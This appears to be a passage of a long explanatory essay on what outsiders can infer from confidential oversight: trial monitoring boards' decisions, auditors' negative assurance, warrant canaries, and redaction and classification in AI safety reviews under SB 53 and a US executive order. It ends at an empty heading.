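Suppose a trial has one interim analysis, halfway through, and a 90 per cent chance of detecting the benefit its planners hope for. An O'Brien–Fleming boundary for that analysis is a *z* of about 2.78, which the drug reaches only if it looks about 1.2 times as good as the planners hoped. If they hoped for a 25 per cent reduction in heart attacks, an outsider who learns that the trial is continuing can infer that the reduction so far is probably below 30 per cent.

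When a trial continues past its halfway analysis, the public learns little about whether the drug works at all. A drug that works exactly as hoped has only a 31 per cent chance of crossing the stopping boundary at that point, so 69 per cent of such trials continue, as do 99.7 per cent of trials of a useless drug. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should lower the chance that the drug works from 50 to 41 per cent.

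Now suppose the committee will also stop the trial for futility if patients on the drug are doing worse than patients on placebo. This rule ends half the trials of useless drugs but only about 1 per cent of trials of drugs that work as hoped. The message "continue" now raises the chance that the drug works from 50 to 58 per cent, whereas without the futility rule it slightly lowered it.

The public learns more when a committee recommends changing a trial. In 2012 the committee for a leukaemia trial run by Sunesis Pharmaceuticals recommended adding 225 patients to the planned 450. Sunesis had not seen the results, but Scrip's *Stock Watch*, an investor's column, took the increase to mean that the drug was working less well than the company had expected. The trial missed its main goal in 2014. The column also describes how another company, Sellas, enlarged a trial after reviewing the data itself,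 without separating the treatment groups. Sellas's shares fell by more than 40 per cent, and the columnist thought investors would have been more receptive if an independent committee with unblinded data had recommended the change.

*Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board*, a review of the arguments for and against disclosure, warns that a regulator's decision can also reveal something about interim results to people who know the threshold for early approval. When the FDA approved Orexigen's weight-loss pill during the LIGHT trial, for example, anyone who knew the threshold could tell that the early results had ruled out a doubling of heart risk.

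### The hormone trial of 2002

The Women's Health Initiative, a research programme funded by the US government, gave 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 either a daily pill of oestrogen and progestin or a placebo. About six million American women were already taking the combination, some hoping to prevent heart disease.

In 2000 and 2001 the monitoring board had the investigators tell participants that women on hormones were having slightly more heart attacks, strokes and blood clots. The numbers were small and had not crossed the safety boundary, so the board recommended continuing the trial. At its 31 May 2002 meeting, the board saw for the first time that breast cancer cases had crossed the boundary set for them. The planners had set that boundary lower because breast cancer is so serious, according to NIH's *NHLBI Stops Trial of Estrogen Plus Progestin* (2002).

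The increase had appeared suddenly, and the board had data only up to February. *Early end for HRT clinical trial* (2002), published by Fred Hutch, the Seattle cancer centre that coordinated the study, describes how the researchers checked another two months of data in case the increase was a fluke. The result did not change, and the board unanimously recommended stopping the trial.

The funder, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, announced the decision on 9 July. The full paper appeared free on a medical journal's website the same day, so doctors could check the reasons immediately. For every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, there were 8 more breast cancers, 7 more heart attacks, 8 more strokes and 8 more blood clots in the lungs. There were also about 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures, while the number of deaths was almost the same.

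Preparing all this took 39 days, and it was 8 July before participants got letters telling them to stop taking their pills. At the rates the trial found, the delay would have led to about three extra cases of those four illnesses among the roughly 8,500 women assigned to hormones. That is a small number, but the women did not know the delay was exposing them to this added risk.

Longer follow-up confirmed the increase in breast cancer. But the public message went further than the data when Jacques Rossouw, the programme's acting director, said that the harms applied to women of every age. Later analyses suggested a better balance of benefits and harms for women who start hormones around menopause, and in November 2025 the FDA moved to remove its most prominent warnings from these drugs.

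Doctors also applied the news to a drug that the stopped trial had not tested. Within a year, US prescriptions for the combined pill had fallen by about two-thirds, and prescriptions for the best-known oestrogen-only pill had fallen by a third. The programme was testing oestrogen alone in a separate trial, which the institute had said would continue because the balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain.

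### Aducanumab

On 21 March 2019 the drug companies Biogen and Eisai stopped ENGAGE and EMERGE, two identically designed trials of aducanumab, a treatment for early Alzheimer's disease. Biogen (2019) said the monitoring committee had found in a futility analysis that the trials were unlikely to meet their main goal of slowing patients' decline on a scale of memory and everyday functioning. It said the trials were not stopped over safety concerns. It did not release results from either trial or the futility threshold, but promised to present detailed data at future medical meetings. Biogen's shares fell 29 per cent that day.

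Seven months later Biogen announced that it would ask the FDA to approve the drug, and its shares rose by 26 per cent. The futility analysis had used data up to December 2018, from 1,748 patients who had had time to complete 18 months of treatment. By the day before the March announcement, that number had risen to 2,066. In the larger dataset, patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined about 22 per cent more slowly than patients on placebo, a statistically significant difference. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose had done slightly worse than those on placebo.

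The futility calculation had combined the two trials to predict how each would end, which makes sense if a drug works equally well in both. But the results were diverging, so the poor results in ENGAGE lowered the forecast for EMERGE. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* also points out that trials stopped for futility can substantially understate a treatment's effect, for the same reason that trials stopped for success tend to overstate it.

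EMERGE's positive result does not show that the drug worked. Biogen thought EMERGE had done better because more of its patients had received the full high dose for long enough. Critics replied that the company had found this explanation after seeing the results, and that one success and one failure from twin trials could easily be due to chance. In November 2020 the FDA's outside advisers voted heavily against relying on EMERGE. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, because the drug cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain. Biogen gave it up in January 2024.

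The March signal was therefore correct for ENGAGE and wrong, or at least premature, for EMERGE. Outsiders waited seven months for the first figures, 20 months for the FDA's detailed review and three years for the main journal paper. Nobody can find out how the trials would have ended, because the companies stopped them.

### AstraZeneca's 79 per cent

The AstraZeneca case involved an interim result rather than a stopped trial. On 22 March 2021 the company announced that people given its COVID-19 vaccine had developed symptomatic COVID-19 at a rate 79 per cent lower than people on placebo. AstraZeneca's *AZD1222 US Phase III trial met primary efficacy endpoint in preventing COVID-19* (2021) based this efficacy figure on 141 cases among 32,449 participants.

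That night the monitoring board complained to the company and to two US government agencies that some of the information might be out of date. One of the agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, made the complaint public within hours. In a statement reproduced in American Pharmaceutical Review's *NIH Releases Statement on AstraZeneca Vaccine*, it urged AstraZeneca to work with the board and publish up-to-date figures as quickly as possible. The board had written privately, but the Washington Post obtained its letter. According to Fortune (2021), the board wrote that the company had chosen the figure "the most favorable for the study" over the most recent and complete one. National Geographic reported that the board had seen estimates of 69 to 74 per cent and had advised the company to include them in its press release.

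AstraZeneca had a reasonable defence. The 79 per cent figure came from a planned interim analysis with a cut-off of 17 February, and a company that sticks to a planned cut-off cannot pick the date that suits it best. But by late March the cut-off was more than a month old and newer results looked worse. The company could have announced the planned figure and added that later cases pointed to a lower one.

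On 25 March AstraZeneca published a new figure of 76 per cent, based on 190 cases, and said that the board had seen the results (AstraZeneca, 2021). It still did not say how many cases were in each group, as Science News' *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine holds up in an updated analysis of trial data* noted. Outsiders could estimate the split because twice as many people had received the vaccine as the placebo. An efficacy of 76 per cent therefore implies about 62 cases in the vaccine group and 128 in the placebo group. The same calculation for the first announcement gives about 42 and 99. The 49 newer cases therefore split about 20 to 29, which implies an efficacy of only about two-thirds. These estimates are rough because of rounding, but they show why the board cared about cases that changed the headline figure by just three points.

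Simon Collins, who writes about treatments for the charity HIV i-Base, thought the board had undermined confidence in a good vaccine for no clear reason, and asked how the board's estimates could have been "so wrong" (Collins 2021, *US phase 3 results enable FDA review of the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine*). Those estimates look better now that Falsey, Sobieszczyk and their colleagues (2021) have published the full trial results. Their paper came out on 29 September, six months after the first announcement, and put efficacy at 74 per cent, at the top of the board's range. *Durability of protection and immunogenicity of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19) COVID-19 vaccine* reports 67 per cent with data to 30 July, though the virus was changing by then.

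Collins was right that the numbers differed little. The margin of error around the 76 per cent estimate ran from 68 to 82 per cent, which covers nearly every estimate in the dispute. AstraZeneca was right in its first announcement that the vaccine worked, but somewhat too optimistic about how well. The company corrected the announcement within three days, but only after a public rebuke, a remedy that boards almost never have. *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board* reports that an earlier British review found "near unanimity" that boards' deliberations should stay confidential.

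### Lenacapavir in 2024

Gilead, an American drug company, disclosed much more when it ended the blinded part of a trial called PURPOSE 1. The trial tested whether lenacapavir, an injection given twice a year, could protect young women in South Africa and Uganda from HIV. On 20 June 2024 Gilead announced that the monitoring committee had recommended offering the injection to everyone in the trial. It immediately published the number of infections in each group: none among 2,134 women on lenacapavir, 16 among 1,068 on Truvada, the standard daily pill, and 39 among 2,136 on a newer pill.

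The company held back the full analysis and most of the safety data for 34 days, until it presented them at a conference and published them in a journal. The infection counts matched those first announced. That September, a second trial, mostly in men who have sex with men, reported two infections among 2,180 people on lenacapavir. The FDA approved the injection in June 2025.

Gilead's headline had been "100% efficacy", but a drug with no failures so far will usually have some later, as this one did with the two infections in the second trial.

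### How much early stopping exaggerates

A committee stops a trial for benefit when the results look unusually good, which can be partly luck, so the results can overstate the treatment's benefit. To estimate by how much, *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but had not stopped early for benefit.

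A trial's relative risk is the risk of a bad outcome on the treatment divided by the risk without it. On average, the relative risk in the trials stopped early was 0.71 times that in the other trials (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the other trials found that a drug cut heart attacks by 20 per cent, a stopped trial would typically have found a 43 per cent cut. The gap was largest in stopped trials with fewer than 500 events. For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials combined did not show a significant benefit.

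Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, used simulated trials, so they knew the true effect of every imaginary drug. They ran a million trials of each kind and selected those that showed a significant benefit. The table gives medians.

| Simulated trials that found a benefit | Events | Risk reduction observed | True risk reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
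| Small trial, stopped early | 72 | 54.8% | 38.6% |
| Small trial, run to the end | 194 | 32.3% | 27.0% |
| Large trial, stopped early | 588 | 28.1% | 26.0% |

Even the trials that ran to the end overestimated the benefit, because Liu and Garrison had selected the successful ones. The size of the overestimate depended more on the number of events than on whether the trial stopped early. Small trials that stopped early were often wrong about the size of the benefit, but the drug was actually harmful in fewer than 1 per cent of them. These results depend on Liu and Garrison's assumption that half of new drugs do nothing and few have large effects.

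### The statisticians' reply

Several groups of statisticians objected to the 2010 study in letters to the journal. Scott Berry and two colleagues argued that the study had sorted the trials by their results, so it was no surprise that the results differed. They compared this to moving the patients who did well into the treatment group after a trial had ended. Goodman, Berry and Wittes (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, added that trials of the same drug vary by chance, and that those that happen to show the largest benefit are the most likely to stop early. In their view, an average of all the trials is accurate, and leaving out the stopped ones would underestimate the benefit.

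Law, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing precision-weighted bias as a performance measure*, illustrate the point with a useless drug and an unrealistically simple rule that stops a trial halfway if the drug looks at all beneficial. Suppose the half of trials that stop overstate the benefit by 8 points on average. The trials that continue are 8 points too low at that stage, but the data they collect afterward are accurate, so they finish 4 points too low. A simple average of all the trials is 2 points too high. But the trials that continued have twice as many patients and should get twice the weight, which makes the average error (8 − 4 − 4) ÷ 3, or zero.

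Gordon Guyatt, Dirk Bassler and Victor Montori answered that real trials do not behave like this. Journals publish successes more readily than failures, and an apparent success can discourage researchers from running the later trials that would balance it. Researchers run no further trial after about half of all early stops for benefit. Goodman had earlier recommended comparing the stopped trials with all trials, including the stopped ones. When the three did so, the ratio was still 0.85.

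Much of this dispute is about two different questions. A review that combines every trial of a drug should normally include those that stopped early, but someone reading about a single small trial that stopped because the drug works should expect the true benefit to be smaller than reported. Susan Ellenberg, David DeMets and Thomas Fleming, who defended early stopping, accepted this and noted that statisticians can correct for the overestimate, although they do so less often than they should.

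They were more worried that doctors would keep trials going just to get a more precise estimate. One trial in people with oesophageal cancer stopped after about 90 patients. After three years, 30 per cent of those who had radiotherapy as well as chemotherapy were alive, and none of those who had chemotherapy alone. Guyatt and his colleagues would reply that few trials stopped early look like that one, and that doctors need an accurate estimate of a drug's benefit when it has serious side effects or there is a good alternative.

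### A rule beforehand and data afterwards

Outsiders could check the decision to stop the hormone trial because the planners had set a threshold for breast cancer before they saw any results, and the investigators published the number of cases on the day of the announcement. Readers could use those numbers to confirm that the results had crossed the threshold instead of taking the board's word for it. Because the threshold was set in advance, they could also rule out that somebody had searched through a dozen diseases for one that looked alarming.

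Many published reports of trials stopped early have omitted details about the decision to stop. *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit*, a 2005 review of 143 such trials, found that 48 of the papers did not report whether a stopping rule had informed the decision, 45 did not identify the interim analysis that led to it, and 129 reported no analysis that corrected for stopping early.

Sponsors also need to say how old the data are. Biogen stopped its trials on data that were nearly three months old, and AstraZeneca announced a result that was more than a month old. In both cases, newer data changed the results. The hormone researchers had the same problem in May 2002, but they looked at the newer data before anyone made an announcement.

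## Warrant canaries and statements that nothing was found

A trial committee's advice to continue means little to outsiders unless they know which results would have made it advise stopping. Negative assurance, a statement that a reviewer found nothing of a given kind rather than that all is well, is also hard for outsiders to judge, because its value depends on how hard the reviewer looked. PCLOB gave negative assurance when it reported no sign that anybody had used the NSA's phone records for blackmail. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee did so in 2007, when it reported no evidence that British agencies were complicit in rendition.

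A warrant canary is a statement that its publisher has not received a secret order. The publisher withdraws the statement if it receives one. To interpret the statement's disappearance, readers need to know what else could have caused it.

### What auditors do before they say they found nothing

Accountants have detailed rules for negative assurance. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for auditors around the world, defines two levels of assurance in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). This standard covers subjects other than past accounts, such as a company's sustainability report. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer must reduce the risk of missing a significant error to an "acceptably low level", and then gives a positive opinion on the information. For limited assurance, the reviewer may accept a higher risk and says only whether anything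 came to light that suggests a significant error. The usual phrase is "nothing has come to our attention".

| Task | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking for errors | Identify areas where a significant error is likely, and examine those | Identify and assess the risks of significant error, and respond to each |
| The company's internal controls | Consider the process that produced the information | Evaluate how the relevant controls work and confirm, by more than asking staff, that they exist |
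| Testing the controls | No specific requirement | Required if the reviewer relies on them, or if other tests cannot provide enough evidence |
| After a sign of trouble | Investigate until it is clear whether there is probably a significant error | Revise the assessment of risk and change the planned work |

Auditors' reviews of quarterly company accounts are a familiar example. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. In the model report from the PCAOB's *AS 4105 ARM Amendment*, the auditor names the company and the months covered, and writes that "we are not aware of any material modifications" the accounts need. The auditor must add that a review is "substantially less in scope than an audit". A review consists mainly of questioning the people responsible for the accounts and checking whether the figures make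 sense together. The IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Review Engagements 2410 (Revised)* (2026) would keep this distinction between a review and an audit.

Suppose a company records sales to customers who don't exist. If the totals look plausible and the managers tell the same story, a review may well find nothing. An auditor who compares invoices with shipping records is more likely to find the fraud.

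In a made-up example, 20 of 100 companies have a serious error in their accounts. If reviewers catch 30 per cent of the errors, they will give clean statements to 94 companies, 14 of which (15 per cent) have an error. If auditors catch 90 per cent, they will give clean opinions to 82 companies, two of which (2 per cent) have an error. The reviewers' statements are true even for the 14 companies with errors, because the reviewers did find nothing.

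Under the 2013 standard, a reviewer who expects the client's restrictions to prevent any conclusion must normally refuse the job. A reviewer who discovers the problem later may have to withdraw or state that no conclusion is possible. Readers can learn about the problem from such a statement, but they may never hear about a withdrawal. The PCAOB's rules partly address this gap. If auditors tried to review required quarterly figures but could not, they had to say so in the annual report and explain why.

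### Library signs and rsync.net

After the Patriot Act of 2001 made it easier for the FBI to demand library records in secret, some American librarians put up signs saying that the FBI had not been there and asking visitors to watch for the sign's removal. While a sign was up, visitors could conclude that the librarian who posted it probably knew of no such demand. If it disappeared, they could suspect the FBI, but a cleaner might have taken it down.

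The data storage company rsync.net publishes a warrant canary each week, signed cryptographically so that nobody without its key can forge one. Each message includes recent news headlines, which prove that the company did not write it far in advance. In the message of 14 July 2025, the company stated that nobody had ever served a warrant on it or its staff, or searched its sites in Denver, Zurich, Hong Kong and Fremont (rsync.net, *Warrant Canary*, 2025).

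Readers can be confident that they know who signed the message and that it is no older than the headlines, but the company warns that somebody could force it to sign a false one. The wording is broader than it needs to be, because an ordinary police warrant would end the canary even though such a warrant need not be secret. It may also be too narrow, because the FBI often demands customer records with a national security letter, which it issues without a judge and which is not strictly a warrant.

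### Apple and the reporting bands

According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Apple stated in November 2013 that it had never received an order under Section 215, the law behind the NSA's phone records programme. Apple added that it would expect to challenge such an order. Its later reports omitted the statement, and in September 2014 many journalists concluded that Apple had received an order.

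A more ordinary explanation is that the disclosure rules had changed. Until 2014 the government classified even the total number of national security demands a company had received. That January it began to let companies publish totals in broad bands, and Apple (2014) replaced its earlier U.S. figures. In 2015 Congress wrote a wider set of reporting options into law. *Public reporting by persons subject to orders* (2019), the section of the U.S. Code that contains them, covers national security letters and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA).

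| How often | What the company may report | Lowest band |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twice a year | Letters, FISA orders for content and other FISA orders, separately, with some further detail | 0–999 |
| Twice a year | The same three categories, with less detail | 0–499 |
| Twice a year | All demands combined | 0–249 |
| Once a year | All demands combined | 0–99 |

The lowest reporting band always includes zero, so a company that has received one letter and no FISA orders cannot say that it has received no FISA orders. Ars Technica's *No, Apple probably didn't get new secret gov't orders to hand over* pointed out that Apple had almost certainly received a demand under Section 702, because a leaked NSA slide listed it as a source. If so, the government's new position would have stopped Apple from repeating its denial about Section 215, whether or not the denial was still true.

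Readers could therefore conclude almost nothing from the canary's disappearance. They learned more from the statement that replaced it, which said Apple "has not received any orders for bulk data" (quoted in *Apple's Canary Fails to Chirp*, a post on the blog of MTLR, a Michigan law review). That ruled out something like the phone records programme, though Apple did not define "bulk".

### Reddit, Pinterest and Canary Watch

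Reddit said on 29 January 2015 that it had never received a national security letter, a FISA order or any other classified request for user information. Its next annual report, published on 31 March 2016, left the statement out. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told users he had been "advised not to say anything one way or the other" (Meyer, 2016, *How Reddit Strongly Hinted It Received a Secret Surveillance Order*).

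This was much better evidence than Apple's silence. Just Security's *Bye-Bye Birdie* explained that the government's rule did not apply to a company that had never received a national security request. If Reddit had still received none, it could have repeated the statement, and Huffman could have said that someone forgot to include it. Readers could reasonably conclude that Reddit had received at least one request, but not what kind it was or how many people it affected. Schneier (2016), in *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*, could not think of anything useful to do with the news. Just Security agreed that users had little reason to leave the site, but thought the episode had at least made people ask about secret requests.

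Pinterest gave a similar signal without removing anything. It had been reporting zero national security requests, and in 2015 it switched to "0–249". The band was supposed to conceal small numbers, but a company with no requests could have kept reporting zero, so the change strongly implied that Pinterest had received its first.

EFF and four partners ran a website called Canary Watch to track warrant canaries. It listed 11 canaries at the start and almost 70 when it closed about a year later, in 2016. EFF reported that companies updated their canaries days or weeks late, reworded them, or moved them to new addresses. Some canaries vanished and came back unchanged. These irregularities caused many false alarms, and EFF concluded that nobody could know for certain what a change meant. It also stated that no court order or government request had prompted the closure.

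A company's denial may not settle whether it has received a demand. *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died* (Schneier, 2018) discussed SpiderOak, an encrypted backup company. A commenter apparently speaking for the company replied that it had received no demand and had not removed its canary, but another commenter refused to believe this. NLnet's *Canarytail*, a later attempt to standardise and automate canaries, won a grant in 2021 but never took place.

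### Whether the government can compel a false statement

Supporters of canaries argue that the government can order a company to keep quiet but not to lie. The First Amendment restricts both kinds of order, but courts have long upheld some secrecy orders, and forcing a company to lie to the public seems harder to justify. No American court is publicly known to have ruled on the question. Reddit removed its canary, so the government probably did not try to make the company keep it.

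Prosecutors could also avoid the compelled speech question by treating the removal itself as an illegal disclosure. Moxie Marlinspike, who co-created the messaging app Signal, wrote that every lawyer he had consulted thought removal would probably have the same legal consequences as announcing the order. Schneier called canaries a "high-school trick" that would not fool a judge, though he admitted they seemed to be working. That may be because a public prosecution would confirm the fact the government wanted to hide.

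A government can also ban the original statement. Australian law forbids people to reveal that a warrant for a journalist's communications data exists or does not exist. This is narrower than the general ban on canaries that the Daily Dot reported in 2016.

### Twitter's attempt to publish exact numbers

Twitter challenged the reporting bands in court in October 2014. That April, it had sent the FBI a draft report on the demands it had received in the second half of 2013. It wanted to give exact numbers, including "zero" where that was true, or narrower bands that began at one. The FBI replied that the figures were classified, but that Twitter could say the demands affected only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of its users.

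In *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding ordinary test for a restriction on speech, and still ruled for the government. An FBI official had argued that exact figures would show terrorists and foreign spies which services the government was watching and which were safe. The official also argued that if Twitter published its figures, other companies would want to do the same, and their combined reports would reveal much more. The judges also held that the government did not have to follow the strict procedures that apply to film censors, because Twitter had learned the information from the government in confidence.

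The judges said their analysis depended mainly on classified evidence. Twitter's lawyer had passed a background check, but the government decided he had no need to know this evidence and refused to show it to him. The public therefore has to trust the judges much as it trusts other cleared overseers. One of the three judges thought the unclassified evidence was enough by itself, which makes the ruling a little easier for outsiders to assess. EFF called the ruling "a new low in judicial deference". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 8 January 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*, which uses Twitter's new name.

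The ruling did not settle whether the government can force a company to keep a false canary, because Twitter was asking to publish accurate information. But it weakens the legal position of canaries. The court accepted that the number of demands can be a legitimate secret even when it is zero, and a judge who agrees could easily treat the deliberate removal of a canary as a disclosure.

### How much a disappearance reveals

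Suppose 1,000 companies publish canaries and 100 of them have received a secret order. Eighty per cent of the companies with an order remove their canaries, and the rest keep publishing them, perhaps because they fear prosecution. Five per cent of the companies without an order also remove theirs, through carelessness or a change of policy.

Readers will then see 80 removals caused by orders and 45 false alarms. The probability that a missing canary means an order is

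(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64.

When a company removes its canary, the probability that it has received an order rises from 10 to 64 per cent. Of the 875 canaries still up, 20 belong to companies with orders, so if a company keeps its canary up, the probability falls to about 2 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how companies behave.

| Removal if there is an order | Removal if there is none | Chance of an order after removal | Chance of an order if the canary stays |
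| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1% | 90% | 2.2% |
| 80% | 5% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 5% | 40% | 7.6% |
| 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |

Carelessness, which Canary Watch repeatedly encountered, makes a canary's removal much less informative but barely weakens the reassurance from one that stays up. Fear of prosecution weakens both signals (fourth row). The last row resembles Apple's case, in which a new rule gave companies a reason to drop the statement whether or not they had received the order it mentioned.

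The starting probability also matters. Suppose only 1 per cent of companies have an order, and the removal rates are still 80 per cent for companies with an order and 5 per cent for those without. A removal then raises the chance that a company has an order to only 14 per cent. When a very small company's canary disappears, the most likely explanation is that someone forgot to update it.

### Reviews that vanish without notice

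An overseer that may withdraw without announcing it creates a different problem, because outsiders don't know that a review is missing. Suppose reviewers examine 100 companies and find something bad at 20. Half of those 20 reviews end quietly, and nobody outside learns that they began. Of the 90 published reviews, 10, or 11 per cent, still concern a bad case.

If the published reports are frank, readers can identify those 10 companies, but they will think trouble is about half as common as it is. If the reports are so bland that the bad cases look like the others, readers have to assume an 11 per cent chance of trouble at any company with a published report, which is only a little better than the original 20 per cent.

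If all 20 bad reviews were missing, the published reports would be more reassuring, because the remaining 80 would all concern sound companies. The missing reviews would mislead people dealing with companies that have no report. Suppose another 100 companies were never reviewed and 20 of them are also bad. If 10 of the bad reviews are missing, outsiders see 110 companies without a report, of which 30 are bad. That is 27 per cent, compared with 20 per cent of all the companies, so the lack of a report is only a weak warning.

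If the reviewers had announced every review when it began, readers would have noticed the 10 missing reports, all of which concern bad cases. In practice, some reviews end for innocent reasons, such as a lack of money. If a tenth of the 80 sound reviews also stop for such reasons, 18 reports are missing, and 10 of them (56 per cent) concern bad cases.

### Making a negative statement useful

A negative statement is most useful when the overseer would almost certainly not make it if there were a problem, and would rarely withhold it for any other reason. Its scope must therefore be exact. Readers of "no warrants" need to know whether a national security letter counts, and readers of "no evidence of misuse" need to know which records the reviewer searched and what counted as misuse. The secret interpretation of Section 215 would not have met the requirement in the IAASB's 2013 standard that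 the criteria be available to the people who will rely on the conclusion.

Fixed dates make silence easier to recognise. On 13 July, the web service artist.tools promised in its *Warrant canary* (2026) to publish its next statement by 1 October, and said readers could assume it had received a demand if it missed the date. Limiting the period each statement covers also helps. A company that says it has "never" received an order cannot truthfully repeat the statement after receiving one, so its readers learn nothing about later years. An overseer who vouches for six months at a time can refuse to vouch for one period and resume in the next.

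A duty to publish whatever the result removes the choice that left half of the bad reviews unpublished. The overseer can announce each review when it starts, set a date for the report, and publish on that date, even if only to say that it could not reach a conclusion. Clinical trial registries use the same idea, since a sponsor that registers a trial before enrolling patients cannot as easily hide a failure to publish the results.

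Readers should also know the possible reasons for silence in advance. If reviewers can say that eight of the 18 missing reports stopped for lack of money, readers know to worry about the other ten. Readers also need to know the reasons for gaps within a report, so it helped that METR vouched for the redactions in Anthropic's risk report.

If silence can mean only one thing, it reveals the secret, and the government will have a stronger case for forbidding it. An overseer can avoid this by giving silence several possible meanings. It might announce that it will not publish a report if it finds a serious problem, does not get the documents it needs, or cannot accept a redaction. Outsiders would then know not to rely on the organisation's own assurances, but not which of the three had happened.

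## Company secrets and state secrets in AI oversight

An overseer who reads an AI company's safety evidence may have to keep it secret for the company, for a government, or for both. Commercial confidentiality comes from a contract or trade secret law, so the company can release the information whenever it likes. An overseer who breaches that confidentiality usually risks a civil lawsuit. An overseer who reveals classified information can go to prison, and officials may bar even the company from disclosing it.

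Some information is dangerous to publish, whoever owns it. If a model explains how to make a virus more contagious, the transcript would help a terrorist even if it were useless to competitors. American law has no general category of secrecy for such material, so the legal basis for keeping it secret depends on who holds it. A company can treat the transcript as confidential, and a government laboratory can classify it.

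### California's rules on redaction

California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), or SB 53, requires AI developers to publish certain safety documents and limits what they may redact from them. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments.

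A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away. It must also keep the full text for five years. A reader might learn that a company had cut two paragraphs about its training methods to protect a trade secret, whereas readers of the Senate's report on CIA detention saw only black bars where text had been removed.

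This arrangement is weak because the developer decides which cuts are necessary, and SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to compare the full and published versions. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, and the full text would be good evidence, but the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect a violation. The maximum penalty for one violation is also at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

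Under SB 53, California officials receive some information that the public does not. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control of a model, within 15 days. The state's public records law does not apply to either kind of report. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor anonymised incident totals each year, but SB 53 does not require it to report anything about the internal assessments.

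### The British request for METR's full report

SB 53's redaction rules cover the documents that developers publish to comply with the act, not reports by outside reviewers. Anthropic used a right in its agreement with METR when it cut much of the evidence from METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, asking for the unredacted report or the missing material in some other form (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). He also asked for the basis of each redaction and gave Anthropic until 4 December.

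Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. In the company's letter, White (2026) gave one explanation for all the redactions, that the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other AI developers. White also conceded that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

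Byrne's distinction is sound, and Anthropic had already relied on it by showing the same evidence to METR. But a parliamentary committee is harder to bind to secrecy than METR, which had signed a contract. Nobody can sue members of Parliament for what a committee publishes, and in 2018 another Commons committee published internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. Anthropic did not raise this objection. If it had, the committee could have offered to send a few members to read the report at the company's offices without taking a copy.

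### The classified tests

The main American scheme for reviewing new AI models relies on classification. Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires officials to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure what AI models can do in cyberspace. It also requires them to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

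A company that takes part can ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies. If it does, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare. The company also helps officials choose the partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a licensing requirement.

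This arrangement combines both kinds of secrecy, because officials must protect the company's confidential information and intellectual property, and the tests themselves are government secrets. Officials may share a model's results with its developer "as appropriate", but the developer probably could not publish a classified score, just as Twitter could not publish exact numbers of surveillance demands. An AI company can still publish its own tests of the same model, because officials may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it.

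The order does not require officials to tell Congress or the public how many models they have tested or what they found. Hickok (2026) noted in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order also gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. The congressional intelligence committees could ask for this information, but officials could argue that testing a commercial product is not an intelligence activity.

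Earlier government testing was only partly open. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models. These did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation still published some assessments. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026).

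### What the government has refused to release

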